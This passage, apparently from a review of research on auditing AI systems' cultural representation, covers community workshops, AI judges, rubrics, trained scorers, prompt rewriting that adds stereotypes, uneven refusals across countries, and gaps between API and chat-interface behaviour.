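Qadri, Díaz and colleagues made a general case for this practice in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025). In a thick evaluation, people who know a culture explain what an output means to them, rather than only giving it a score. The name echoes "thick description", a term associated with the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. In his example, a twitch of the eyelid and a wink look the same on camera, and only someone who knows the social setting can tell them apart.

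In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that a portrayal has no fixed meaning for a test to measure, because people continually interpret and dispute it. They conclude that a list of features drawn up in advance captures the view of whoever wrote it. They propose collecting people's reasons and letting people argue with one another.

One objection to using discussions is that they are hard to repeat, while a company needs comparable measurements of its old and new models to know whether the new one is better. This objection reflects a deeper disagreement about how to interpret differing judgements. If cultural accuracy is a property that each rater perceives imperfectly, the differences are noise and the auditor should average them out, but if accuracy depends on who is judging, the differences are part of the finding and averaging removes them.

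Kiden and colleagues, at three British universities, set out to build a conventional benchmark. In early 2025 they held three online workshops with 34 people from countries including Kenya, Lebanon, Mexico and Myanmar, and showed them a long list of cultural elements to test. Participants with a background in cultural studies warned against any universal test, and the researchers dropped the benchmark.

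In one workshop exercise, the first prompt to Google's Gemini was for an image of children engaging with technology. The result showed them in what looked like a museum. Participants then changed the prompt to African children, and finally to African children in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought the last image reflected daily life in rural Africa, and a Lebanese participant also thought such pictures reflected existing realities. A British participant disliked the "regimented" way the children were lined up, which reminded her of the pictures that aid agencies and the United Nations have long distributed.

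These judgements are compatible, because a village school can look exactly like the picture and the picture can still repeat a fundraising convention that presents African children as recipients of help. A rater asked only whether the picture is realistic could not report the second point. None of the three participants was identified as Congolese, however, so neither side had special authority.

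The researchers then tried a method that combines discussion with scores. Evaluators first write down who they are and what they expect to see, so that the images can't shape their expectations. They generate at least three images for each prompt, rate every image, and discuss the results with others from the same culture. The team tested the method with 13 prompts for each of eight countries, which gave 312 Gemini images. Researchers from those countries rated them together with 16 outsiders, two or three per country. In all, 59 people from 19 countries took part in the workshops and the evaluation.

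The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the images and considered about half of those demeaning. Ugandan evaluators found 60 per cent of the images of Uganda demeaning. Even requests for Kampala, the capital, produced rural scenes and poor people, and one evaluator feared that such pictures would put tourists off. Swiss evaluators saw a stereotype in every image of Switzerland, so a count of stereotypes alone would have ranked Switzerland as worse than Uganda. But none struck them as demeaning, because the images matched the idealised picture the country uses to attract tourists.

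Ratings could also mislead without the discussion. Irish evaluators gave fairly positive emotional scores to pictures of families, yet complained that many of the pictures included alcohol. They had laughed at the images, including one of people gazing adoringly at a pint of Guinness, and the laughter may have raised the scores.

### Where AI judges agree with people

Large audits depend on software, so it matters whether an AI judge reaches the same verdicts as people who know the culture. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human verdicts in five African communities: the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa, and speakers of Xichangana in Mozambique. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft.

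Seven language models wrote 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Each story had four paragraphs, each with a picture. The stories were in English, except those for Mozambique, which were in Portuguese. Nineteen people from the five communities, whom the researchers call culture representatives, practised for a week and then each assessed roughly 40 stories about their own community. They marked the words and parts of images that affected their judgement, and gave each story a score from 0 to 100. Each community's representatives then met for three two-hour discussions of the ratings.

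These discussions produced a list of eight kinds of problem in the stories. Some are plain errors, such as substitution (sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories about the Kikuyu, the Luo and the AmaXhosa) and hallucination (a story about the AmaXhosa described umxhentso, a traditional dance, as something to eat). Other stories broke a norm, as when a Mozambican character kept his hat on in a hospital, or used the wrong register, as when Mozambicans spoke a Portuguese full of Brazilian constructions.

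Forced insertion is harder to detect because the individual facts are right. One story gave a character a Kikuyu name but surrounded it with details from other cultures, so the name seemed "thrown in". Pictures could also contradict the text, or repeat the same narrow set of tropes. Stories in the remaining category, omission, contained no errors but hardly any culturally specific details, so an evaluator who only counts mistakes would give them full marks. An AmaXhosa participant said that anyone from any culture could have told one of these stories.

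Five AI judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, scored the same stories on the same scale. The correlations between their scores and the average human score were 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo stories, 0.67 to 0.80 for the Hausa stories, and a moderate 0.50 to 0.64 for the Kikuyu stories. For the AmaXhosa stories, the correlations were 0.26 to 0.40, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

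With about 40 stories per community, these figures are imprecise, but the gap between communities is too large to be chance. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.10 to 0.63 for the best AmaXhosa result and 0.68 to 0.90 for the worst Luo result. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the gap either, because the AmaXhosa representatives agreed with one another about as much as the Luo representatives did.

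The AI judges failed differently on the Mozambican stories, scoring them 35 to 45 points above the representatives' average of 24.5. The correlations were also weak (0.39 to 0.51), but they are hard to interpret because the representatives scored nearly all the stories low and agreed poorly about small differences. The inflated scores are the clearer problem, since an auditor who relied on any of these judges would have called the stories acceptable. Ochieng and colleagues can't say whether the cause was the language, the country or something else, because only the Mozambican stories were in Portuguese.

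For the Kikuyu, two of the AI judges instead scored stories 14 to 16 points below the people's average, so no single adjustment could correct a judge for every community. Ochieng and colleagues recommend checking an AI judge against local people in each community before using it there, comparing both how it ranks outputs and how high it scores them. Their judges received a general scoring guide without local examples, so calibrated judges might do better.

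### Rubrics from workshops

Another approach is to ask people for the criteria and have software use them to judge the images. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried this with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two states in southern India. They treat a community as people with a shared identity, so the culture can be that of blind people as well as that of a region.

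The researchers chose two objects for each group, such as the guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body, and the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border. In hour-long workshops, participants looked at generated images and real photographs, or heard descriptions of them. They said whether each could represent the object to the general public, then named the features that mattered most. The researchers condensed the answers into five to ten yes-or-no criteria per object, and an image must meet all of them to pass. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not be a wooden walking stick.

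The workshops supplied knowledge that a language model lacked. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write rubrics, its rubric for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person. Its rubric for the mridangam, a south Indian drum, left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. Participants also expressed preferences that factual knowledge alone could not supply. Braille notetakers can have either an ordinary or a braille keyboard, but blind participants wanted images to show the braille one, partly because such images support their campaign for public spending on accessible technology.

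When a researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop images, the result matched the majority's verdict for over 80 per cent of them. This is a weak test, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because those verdicts had shaped the rubrics. They didn't ask new people to judge new images, so nobody knows how well the rubrics would predict such judgements.

Five generators produced 50 images of each object, and a researcher and GPT-4o both checked them to test whether software could apply the rubrics to new images. The two agreed on 78 to 88 per cent of the images, but the generators did so badly that a judge could score well by rejecting every image, as the last column of this table shows.

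| Object | Images the researcher approved | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement from rejecting every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than simply rejecting every image only for the guide cane. It was still more useful than this comparison suggests, because it recognised between 65 and 87 per cent of the acceptable images of four objects, while rejecting everything would miss them all. For the board game, however, it recognised only 22 per cent. It also approved 17 per cent of the racing boats, although none met the rubric. It checked colours well but shapes and arrangements badly, and agreed with the researcher on whether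 the braille was valid in only 39 per cent of cases. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might judge images better.

A rubric has the advantage of showing what is wrong with an image, for example that one generator adds false decoration to the drum while the others leave out the membrane. However, it doesn't record disagreement. Participants differed over whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape, so the researchers left tape out of the rubric, though they recognise that keeping only the agreed points risks reproducing the dominant view. The rubrics also cover objects in isolation, so they can miss a demeaning scene that contains a correct drum.

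### Scorers trained on one person's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) uses no checklists. The researchers, from Microsoft, Canva and two American universities, worked with three disability organisations. One represents blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, and the other two represent people with dwarfism, in Kenya and the United States.

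Each organisation collected 400 photographs that showed its members as they wished to be seen, and described what mattered in each. The researchers used 100 of the descriptions as prompts for three image generators. A project lead from the organisation rated the resulting images from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the community. The researchers then trained a small vision-language model on these ratings, about 300 per organisation, to predict the lead's rating of any new image. They call such a model a community scorer.

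A single overall rating lets a judge weigh an image's strengths against its errors. The lead of the Kenyan blind organisation would rate an image highly if it showed a blind pupil using a device properly in a mixed classroom, even if the device was slightly wrong. Under the rubric method, one failed criterion would be enough to reject the image.

The researchers tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new images per community, which the same leads had rated. They measured agreement between the scorers and the leads with Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of ratings order every pair of images. Tau is 1 if the two sets always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and –1 if they never agree. The scorers reached 0.22 for the Kenyan blind organisation, 0.35 for the Kenyan dwarfism organisation and 0.50 for the American one. Leaving ties aside, a scorer with a tau of 0.22 puts about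 61 per cent of pairs in the same order as the leads, and one with a tau of 0.50 about 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The same model scored about zero without the training, so training on the leads' ratings clearly helped. The improvement over the best existing automatic score was smaller and was not statistically significant for any of the three communities after correction. When used as filters, the scorers let through 20 to 50 per cent of the images the leads considered bad and 69 to 90 per cent of the good ones.

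Part of the problem is that people don't always agree with their own earlier ratings. The lead of the Kenyan blind organisation rated some images again six months later, and the two rounds had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Several of the second ratings were lower because the lead had missed details the first time, such as a blindfold on a blind person. The scorer's agreement with the lead was lower still, at 0.24, so the scorer could still be improved.

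Relying on one rater seems to contradict the idea of asking a community. The researchers reply that the lead speaks with authority gained through consultation. The Kenyan blind organisation, which represents more than 3,000 learners, began with a workshop for 16 visually impaired people. Its lead then consulted over 50 more on visits to schools and colleges across the country. This gives the lead a better claim to speak for others than most focus-group members have. But the test can't show whether the consultation worked, because the researchers trained the scorer on the lead's ratings and checked it against ratings by the same person. Asking other members to rate the new images would have been more informative.

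A score also doesn't show what is wrong with an image, so a developer learns that the image is bad but not what to change. The scorers may also be unreliable on the worst images, because they were trained on few of them. The researchers removed most of the grossly offensive pictures before the rating began, to spare the leads from seeing them.

### Who speaks for a culture

The samples in all these studies are small. A small sample can establish that an error exists, since one knowledgeable person is enough for that, but it can't establish how many members of a culture would object to an image. If one in five would find the image demeaning, a randomly chosen panel of three has about an even chance of including none of them (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a panel of eight has about a 17 per cent chance.

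A vote within a small panel can overrule the evaluator who is right. Gemini generated an image of a "person in Switzerland" wearing Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators rated it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and the only German-speaking one rated it 1. The German speaker was right, having lived closer to the traditions that the system had confused. An auditor could settle this disagreement by looking up the facts, but not the one in the Nigerian group, where a woman found an image demeaning and two men did not.

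High agreement among raters may reflect how similar they are to one another. Kiden and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The average was highest in the Pakistani (0.53) and Irish (0.42) groups, both of which consisted of women of similar age. In the South Korean group, which was more mixed, it was 0.01. An auditor can therefore raise agreement by recruiting people who resemble one another. Kiden and colleagues recommend that auditors publish who the raters were and report their disagreements instead of averaging them out.

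Recruitment can also introduce bias. Participants in the South Asian study had to speak English, and the researchers acknowledge that many were probably urban and upper-class. They also didn't recruit systematically by caste. Without the Dalit participant, the upper-caste Diwali might well have passed as a correct picture of an Indian festival. Bangladeshi participants complained that the largest group in South Asia stands in for everyone, and asking "Indians" can reproduce that problem within India. A smaller group may also be missing from the system entirely. In one of the workshops that Kiden and colleagues held, a participant from Myanmar said that almost every AI platform had failed to produce recognisable images of the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority.

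People who have left a country often judge its portrayal differently from those who stayed. Irish evaluators living abroad objected more strongly to the Guinness than residents did, because it reminded them of remarks they had heard from foreigners. The pattern was reversed in the Nigerian group, where the woman who objected was the only member still living in Nigeria. Arguably, only residents know what a place looks like today, which is a good reason to prefer them on questions such as whether people in Kampala live in thatched huts. But emigrants have more experience of how foreigners treat them because of such images, and that treatment is part of the harm auditors are trying to detect. Auditors can recruit both groups and report their answers separately.

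The work also takes a lot of time, and pay varies between studies. The 19 representatives in the African study made 18,805 annotations, or nearly 1,000 each, and attended six hours of discussions. They received an internet allowance and gift vouchers. Johnson and colleagues paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees, about £5, and lower prices in India explain only part of that gap. Participants in the South Asian study each received more, the local equivalent of $300. The disability organisations' contracts included financial support.

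Fair pay answers only part of the complaint. Most of these studies come from Google or Microsoft, and participants' knowledge could improve the products those companies sell. Johnson and colleagues warn that participants may see no improvement in deployed systems, and say researchers should be honest about this from the start. Some participants in workshops run by Kiden and colleagues wanted communities to keep control of the cultural data they contribute, which also raises the question of who owns an audit's tools. Using only software to judge outputs would spare people this work, but whoever trained that software would then set the standard.

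### What people want protected

Surveys can reach far more people than workshops, but in less depth. The 13-country survey by van Liemt and colleagues also asked which three aspects of identity mattered most to people's culture. Religion or tradition was the most common answer, chosen by 48 per cent. The share ranged from 32 per cent in Italy and South Korea to 71 per cent in Cameroon. About two thirds of those who chose it also considered it a sensitive subject for AI. Ethnicity or tribe mattered to 70 per cent of Nigerians and 12 per cent of Italians.

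These figures can help an auditor decide which subjects to test first in each country, although some are rough. Only 56 people answered in Cameroon, so the margin of error there is about 13 percentage points. All the Nigerian respondents were under 35.

In most of the countries, including India and Italy, at least 30 per cent of respondents wanted some aspects of their culture kept out of AI. Respondents in every country mentioned religion, including sacred symbols, practices and texts. One respondent in Cameroon named ancestral libations, the drinks people pour out for the dead. A Brazilian objected to commercial images of samba and Carnival stripped of their context. Others wanted AI to avoid painful history, such as slavery in the United States or massacres in Indonesia. A German respondent who worried about fakes wanted no pictures of people.

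Such wishes make it harder to decide what counts as erasure. An auditor who requests an image of a sacred rite and gets a refusal might conclude that the system lacks knowledge of that culture, but some members would call the refusal correct. One participant in the workshops run by Kiden and colleagues suggested that a system should decline to depict communities that don't want it to. Historical events are harder still to judge, because people connected to the same events can want opposite things. Bangladeshi participants in the South Asian study wanted the liberation war shown accurately, whereas the Indonesian respondent preferred that AI not show massacres at all. Auditors therefore need to ask whether people want a subject depicted before assessing how well the system depicts it.

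## Prompt rewriting as a hidden source of stereotypes

People who know a culture can say what is wrong with an image of it, but not which part of the system caused the error. In many commercial systems, one possible cause is prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it. Prompt revision added the pyramids behind the Egyptian runner, and Urman and colleagues designed their whole audit around it.

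### From request to image

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT handles an image request. Suppose a user asks for "an opposition politician in Australia", one of the prompts in the audit. The chat model can refuse. A classifier checks whether the text is permitted, and the system compares it with lists of blocked terms. If the request passes, a language model rewrites it, and the image model draws what the rewrite describes. In the audit, DALL-E 3's rewrite described a politician in a dark suit in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala on a eucalyptus tree in the foreground. Another classifier checks the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

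Companies rewrite prompts partly because image models work better with detailed descriptions, which few users write. They also do it to enforce their policies, for instance by removing the names of public figures. In an early trial of DALL-E 3, most of the people in the images were white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people. The company warned at the time that automatic rewriting could change a prompt's meaning and "potentially carry inherent biases".

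Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, found signs of such a bias. The study prompted DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for images of people from 206 countries doing five everyday things. In its rewrites, DALL-E 3 added "traditional" to 88 per cent of the prompts about cooking at home, but to only 1 per cent of those about working on a laptop. The word appeared in 50 per cent of the rewrites for images showing traditional clothing and in 17 per cent of the others.

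That gap doesn't prove that the rewrites caused the traditional clothing. Cooking scenes had the most rewrites containing the word "traditional" and the most traditional clothes, so some of the gap comes from pooling the activities. The word also sometimes described the food. Gemini's API returned no rewritten prompts, yet 26 per cent of Gemini's images showed traditional clothing, compared with 31 per cent of DALL-E 3's. Gemini may have a hidden rewriter that makes similar changes, or its image model may produce the clothes without one.

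### The benchmark

Urman and colleagues built a benchmark called WORLDVIEW from 280 short descriptions of everyday people and situations, such as "a family" or "a lawyer". Each description has 32 versions, for a total of 8,960 prompts. One version is a baseline in English that names no country. Each of the other 31 uses a different pairing of language and place, with the prompt written in that language and naming that place.

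The benchmark covers 25 places and 15 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Some places are paired with several languages (Switzerland with German, French and Italian, for example), which makes 31 pairings in total. Of these, 17 are European, while Cameroon is the only place in sub-Saharan Africa and Mexico the only one in Latin America.

The researchers sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, to Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and to OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They needed systems that returned the rewritten prompt with the image, which ruled out xAI's because it no longer did so. GPT-Image let them choose the language model that rewrote the prompts, and they used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, to save money.

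### Measuring what the rewriting adds

The first of the audit's two scores, the Contextual Markedness Score, measures how much a rewrite changes when the prompt names a place. The system rewrites "a lawyer" and, separately, the Finnish for "a lawyer in Finland". Software converts both rewrites into embeddings, and the score is

1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

If the similarity is 0.7, the markedness is 0.3. A system that rewrites "a lawyer" twice will usually produce two different texts, so the realistic minimum score is above zero. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing places.

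High markedness is not necessarily a fault, since a Finnish courtroom should differ from a generic one. The Cultural Flattening Score tests whether the additions are the same whatever the subject. It relies on TF-IDF, a standard measure that is high for words that are common in one set of texts and rare in others. Words above a threshold count as distinctive of a place. The score is the mean of two shares:

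- Term prevalence: the share of the vocabulary in a place's rewrites that is distinctive.
- Term spread: the share of the place's prompts whose rewrites contain any of its ten most distinctive terms.

If a hypothetical country's 280 rewrites use 400 different terms and 72 of them are distinctive, prevalence is 72 ÷ 400 = 0.18. If at least one of the top ten terms appears in 252 of the 280 rewrites, spread is 252 ÷ 280 = 0.90. The flattening score is then (0.18 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.54.

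Urman and colleagues say they use this ordinary (arithmetic) mean because it penalises an imbalance between the two shares, but the geometric mean would penalise it more. The geometric mean here is the square root of the product, √(0.18 × 0.90) ≈ 0.40. The choice of mean can change a ranking. A second country with a prevalence of 0.40 and a spread of 0.64 would score 0.52 on the arithmetic mean, just below the first country, but 0.51 on the geometric mean, well above it. The researchers found that their rankings were fairly stable when they changed the threshold and the number of top terms, but they used the same kind of mean in all of those checks.

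One could argue for measuring flattening by spread alone, because spread measures how far a few terms reach across subjects. High prevalence could mean that the rewrites draw on a rich local vocabulary, which is closer to the opposite of flattening.

### Which places the rewriters mark and flatten

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom and then Germany. So the rewriters' default scene is closest to an American one. Finland in Finnish had the highest markedness, up to 0.47 with DALL-E 3, followed closely by places in the Middle East and North Africa.

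These scores mix the effect of the place with the effect of the language. The baseline is in English, but 27 of the 31 pairings are in another language, so a rewrite could differ from the baseline because of how the system translated the prompt as well as because the prompt named a place. GPT-Image also left some rewrites in the original language, and the researchers used software to translate those into English. The ten most distinctive terms for China in its rewrites include "information", "main", "tidy", "locate", "word" and "see", which look more like artifacts of translation than references to China.

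Prompt language can't fully explain these differences, though. Australia and India were both more marked when prompted in English than Germany was when prompted in German. The distinctive terms also depend little on language. Nine of DALL-E 3's top ten terms for India are the same in English and Hindi, including "kurta", "rickshaw", "marigold" and "banyan".

The ranking by flattening score was less expected, with Switzerland and the Nordic countries at the top. Finland reached 0.55 in Swedish with GPT-Image, and Switzerland stayed above 0.48 in all three of its languages. Only 15 to 22 per cent of the vocabulary for these places was distinctive, but the top ten terms appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of the prompts. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in rewrites about almost any subject. When the prompt was "a lawyer in Finland", GPT-Image's rewriter put the lawyer in front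 of snow-dusted buildings with a Finnish flag motif.

The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. A simple division between the West and the rest does not fit either end of this ranking. A division between English-speaking countries and others also fails, because Romania is near the bottom and Australia has the same pattern as Switzerland, with a few distinctive terms that appear everywhere.

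Two choices in the method favour this result. The arithmetic mean only lightly penalises the kind of imbalance found in the Swiss and Finnish pairings, although these would also rank high on spread alone. The researchers also deleted the names of countries, cities and languages before counting, but kept regional words such as "Nordic" and "European" because they consider these labels part of how a rewriter characterises a place. Adding "Nordic" to every Finnish prompt therefore raises Finland's score, while adding "French" to every French prompt has no effect on France's. But the Finnish lists also contain snow, pine, birch and lakes, so labels account for only part of the score.

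A high flattening score also doesn't mean that the content is insulting. The Swiss evaluators who worked with Kiden and colleagues found none of the stereotypes of their country demeaning. Urman and colleagues judged for themselves whether the top terms were stereotypes. The dominant terms were "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic" for Egypt, "desert", "thobe" and "palm" for Saudi Arabia, and "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus" for Mexico. Few people would dispute that these are stock images, but the researchers didn't ask Egyptians, Saudis or Mexicans how they felt about them.

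The three systems tended to flatten the same places most. Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.60 to 0.67, so any two systems put roughly four out of five pairs of places in the same order. This suggests a common cause, such as similar training data, although two of the three systems come from OpenAI.

### Testing whether the rewriting is the cause

A stereotyped image that follows a stereotyped rewrite doesn't show that the rewrite caused the stereotype. The image model might have drawn the koala without the rewrite. Between a third and just under half of the words that were distinctive in descriptions of the commercial systems' images were already distinctive in the rewrites, but this is only a correlation.

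Urman and colleagues therefore tested the rewriter outside the commercial system. They used two image models that anyone can download and run without a rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. Each model generated every scene twice with the same settings, once from the original prompt and once from GPT-Image's rewrite of it. The test covered Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, with all prompts in English and about 270 pairs of images per country and model. A vision-language model then described every image.

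This design supports a causal claim because only the text differs within a pair. Whatever SDXL learned about India affects both images, so a consistent difference between them must come from the rewriting. The same reasoning applies to the model that described the images, as long as its biases are the same for both. The table shows how often certain words appeared in the descriptions.

| Image model | Country | Word | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
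|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 12% | 40% |
| Flux | Australia | desert | 0% | 14% |
| Flux | India | kurta | 8% | 17% |
| Flux | United States | suburban | 2% | 13% |
| SDXL | United Kingdom | decker (as in double-decker) | 1% | 13% |
| SDXL | India | unpaved | 7% | 0% |

All these changes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of words tested. The rewrites also made rain, telephone boxes and cobblestones more common in British scenes. Not every added word was a stereotype, since sunsets and sunrises became more common in SDXL's images of the United States.

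Even without prompt rewriting, the image models produced bindis, dhotis and curry for India. SDXL's original images also showed unpaved ground and, in a fifth of the descriptions, doorways. Rewriting removed most of these and added marigolds, rickshaws and cricket, partly replacing images of poverty with the kind found in tourist brochures.

The flattening score of the images rose for all four countries in both models, by about 16 per cent on average. The British scores rose most, by 34 per cent with SDXL and 52 per cent with Flux, while the American scores rose by 7 per cent and 1 per cent. These scores are not on the same scale as those for the rewrites, because the image score adds prevalence and spread instead of averaging them, which is how Britain's could reach 1.29.

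The markedness of the images also rose, significantly in every case except India with SDXL, but this is weaker evidence. The researchers measured markedness as the distance between each image's description and that of a baseline image whose prompt had not been rewritten. Any added detail would increase that distance, whether or not it had anything to do with culture. With Flux, the typical increase was largest for the United States, where the rewriter had added very little distinctive vocabulary. A comparison with equally long rewrites that added no cultural detail would have separated the effect of cultural content from that of added detail in general.

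The four countries in the experiment also do not include the places with the most heavily flattened rewrites. Urman and colleagues partly filled this gap with a Swiss case. They compared images from three versions of each prompt: one in German, French or Italian, one in English with "in Switzerland" added, and GPT-Image's rewrite of the English version. Changing only the language introduced unremarkable words such as "billboard" and "stovetop", while rewriting introduced "lederhosen" and "fondue". The Swiss case makes it less likely that the main result is peculiar to English-speaking countries, but Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Mexico remain untested.

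Another limit is that the researchers chose one small language model to do all the rewriting, and the image models were not those in the commercial products. They also checked the descriptions only informally, against 150 images. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting can cause stereotyped images, but it can't show how much of the stereotyping in DALL-E 3 or Imagen 4 comes from rewriting.

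An auditor could have tested Imagen more directly by sending every prompt to the same commercial system with rewriting on and then off. Urman and colleagues write that users typically can't switch rewriting off, which is true of most people who use an app, but developers can turn it off for Imagen 4, according to Google Cloud's instructions in *Use prompt rewriter*. The same page says that the API returns the rewritten prompt only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so an audit with long prompts would have had no rewrites to examine.

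### Unequal refusals

The filters around the image model also treated places differently. DALL-E 3 returned no image for only 152 of the 8,960 prompts (1.7 per cent), and almost all of these were political. It blocked 72 per cent of the political prompts for China in Chinese, 66 per cent of those for Taiwan, 52 per cent of those for Ukraine in Ukrainian and 50 per cent of those for Russia. The figure was under 17 per cent for the English-speaking countries.

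Taiwan and Ukraine are on this list, so authoritarian government alone doesn't explain the refusals. Conflict may have triggered the filter, although Palestine was not among the four most affected places. The API returned no rewritten text for a refused prompt, so an auditor can't tell whether the user's words or the rewriter's additions triggered the refusal. Language may also be a factor.

Of the other two systems, Imagen 4 refused no prompts. GPT-Image refused some about policing, immigration and politics, but never more than 20 per cent in any category, and its refusals were not strongly concentrated on particular places.

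OpenAI's API blocked even non-political prompts about activities such as cooking and jogging when they named South Sudan, Sudan or Myanmar, so Alsudais had to drop those countries from the study.

### What a repair would involve

Retraining the image model can't remove stereotypes that the rewriter adds to the prompt. It may even make the problem worse if the new model follows prompts more faithfully, because it would more reliably draw a koala whenever the rewriter adds one. The rewriter is easier to change, because a company can edit the language model's instructions without training anything.

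OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique for making the people in generated images more diverse. The company applied it to DALL-E 3's predecessor whenever a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. For DALL-E 3, the company edited the rewriter's instructions for the same purpose. It also tried a second round of rewriting, which raised a score for compliance with its guidelines from 64 to as much as 77, but launched without it after weighing performance against speed and user experience.

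These repairs targeted race and gender, and one side effect was the picnic in which each family member has a different ethnic background. OpenAI acknowledged that the resulting mix of people might not match any specific culture, and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to nonhuman things.

The simplest remedy is to switch the rewriter off, but Google Cloud warns that this may reduce image quality, and the image model can still add stereotypes that the prompt doesn't mention, as it did with India's unpaved streets. It might work better to instruct the rewriter to add local detail only where the subject calls for it, so that it adds snow to a Swiss ski resort but not to a Swiss office. Urman and colleagues didn't test any remedy, and the rewriting that Dai and colleagues tried against stereotypes, described earlier, had only modest success.

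A company that tries this also needs a sound way to tell whether the new rewriter is better. Developers often use automatic scores of how well an image matches its prompt. Alsudais tested three such scores and found that all of them rated images with traditional clothing higher on average, even though no prompt had asked for it. GPT-4.1 mini's scores for DALL-E 3's images averaged 76 out of 100 for those with traditional clothing and 68 for the rest. When Alsudais removed the country from the text, two of the three scores no longer favoured traditional clothing. A developer who used these scores to choose between two rewriters could easily pick the one that adds more stereotypes.

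The three systems in the audit have all reached their announced retirement dates. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 12 May 2026 for DALL-E 3, and OpenAI later set 1 December for GPT-Image-1.5. Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* announced that Imagen would shut down as early as 17 August. OpenAI tells developers that its current image tool still revises prompts automatically and returns the revised text, so auditors can run the same 280 descriptions through the newer models and compare the results.

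## Whether a test through the API describes the product people use

Urman and colleagues collected all their data through APIs, partly because the companies' websites don't show the rewritten prompts. Most auditors use an API because a short program can send thousands of requests overnight, specify which model should answer and save every reply. Each request also starts with no earlier conversation to affect the answer.

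Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Most of them use a website or an app, not the API. An audit through the API is evidence about the website or app only if it behaves like the API.

### The layers between the user and the model

Neumann and Singh (2025) argue in *Caught in the Cascade* that some audits test the bare model and others test the finished application, but few examine how the components in between work together. In their invented example, a user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a mental health chatbot. The memory adds the user's recent messages about deadlines, the chatbot's guidelines lead it to interpret the message as a problem at work, and a safety filter escalates it as possible burnout. A test of the model alone would not predict this outcome.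 Different organisations often control different components, so even the people who run the system may see only their own part.

A chat product and an API can differ in several of these layers:

- Hidden instructions: a chat product puts a text called a system prompt in front of every conversation. Users can't see it and companies rarely disclose it, as *AISPA* (2026) points out. A plain API request doesn't include the product's instructions.
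- Routing: the product may choose which model answers, depending on the user's subscription or on an experiment the company is running.
- Memory and personalisation: the product may draw on earlier conversations and saved preferences.
- Web search: the product may run a search automatically, while an API request normally triggers one only if the developer has enabled it.
- Filters: the company may check requests and answers differently in the product.
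- Post-processing: the product adds formatting and citations, and may alter the answer in other ways.

Any of these could change how a system portrays a culture. If a user's earlier chats mention Lagos, a request for "a wedding" might produce a Nigerian wedding, while the same request through the API would produce the model's default wedding. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that personalisation can give real users of ChatGPT and Gemini answers that differ from the bare model's for the same prompts. The user's subscription can also matter. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, ChatGPT offers its image tool to everyone but limits the variant that reasons before drawing to certain paid plans.

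### Identical prompts, different answers

Neumann and Singh made their case without measurements. Wang and colleagues, at Stanford University, measured the layers' combined effect on text answers by sending identical prompts to the chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the corresponding APIs. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, on subjects such as mathematics, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Between March and May 2026, they ran every question five times through the chat interface and five times through the API.

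The researchers opened a new chat for each question and switched off memory and personalisation, as well as web search in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no switch for web search, so they added a request not to search. Their software waited until every chat window and API connection was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds. An update between the two tests was therefore unlikely to explain a difference in results.

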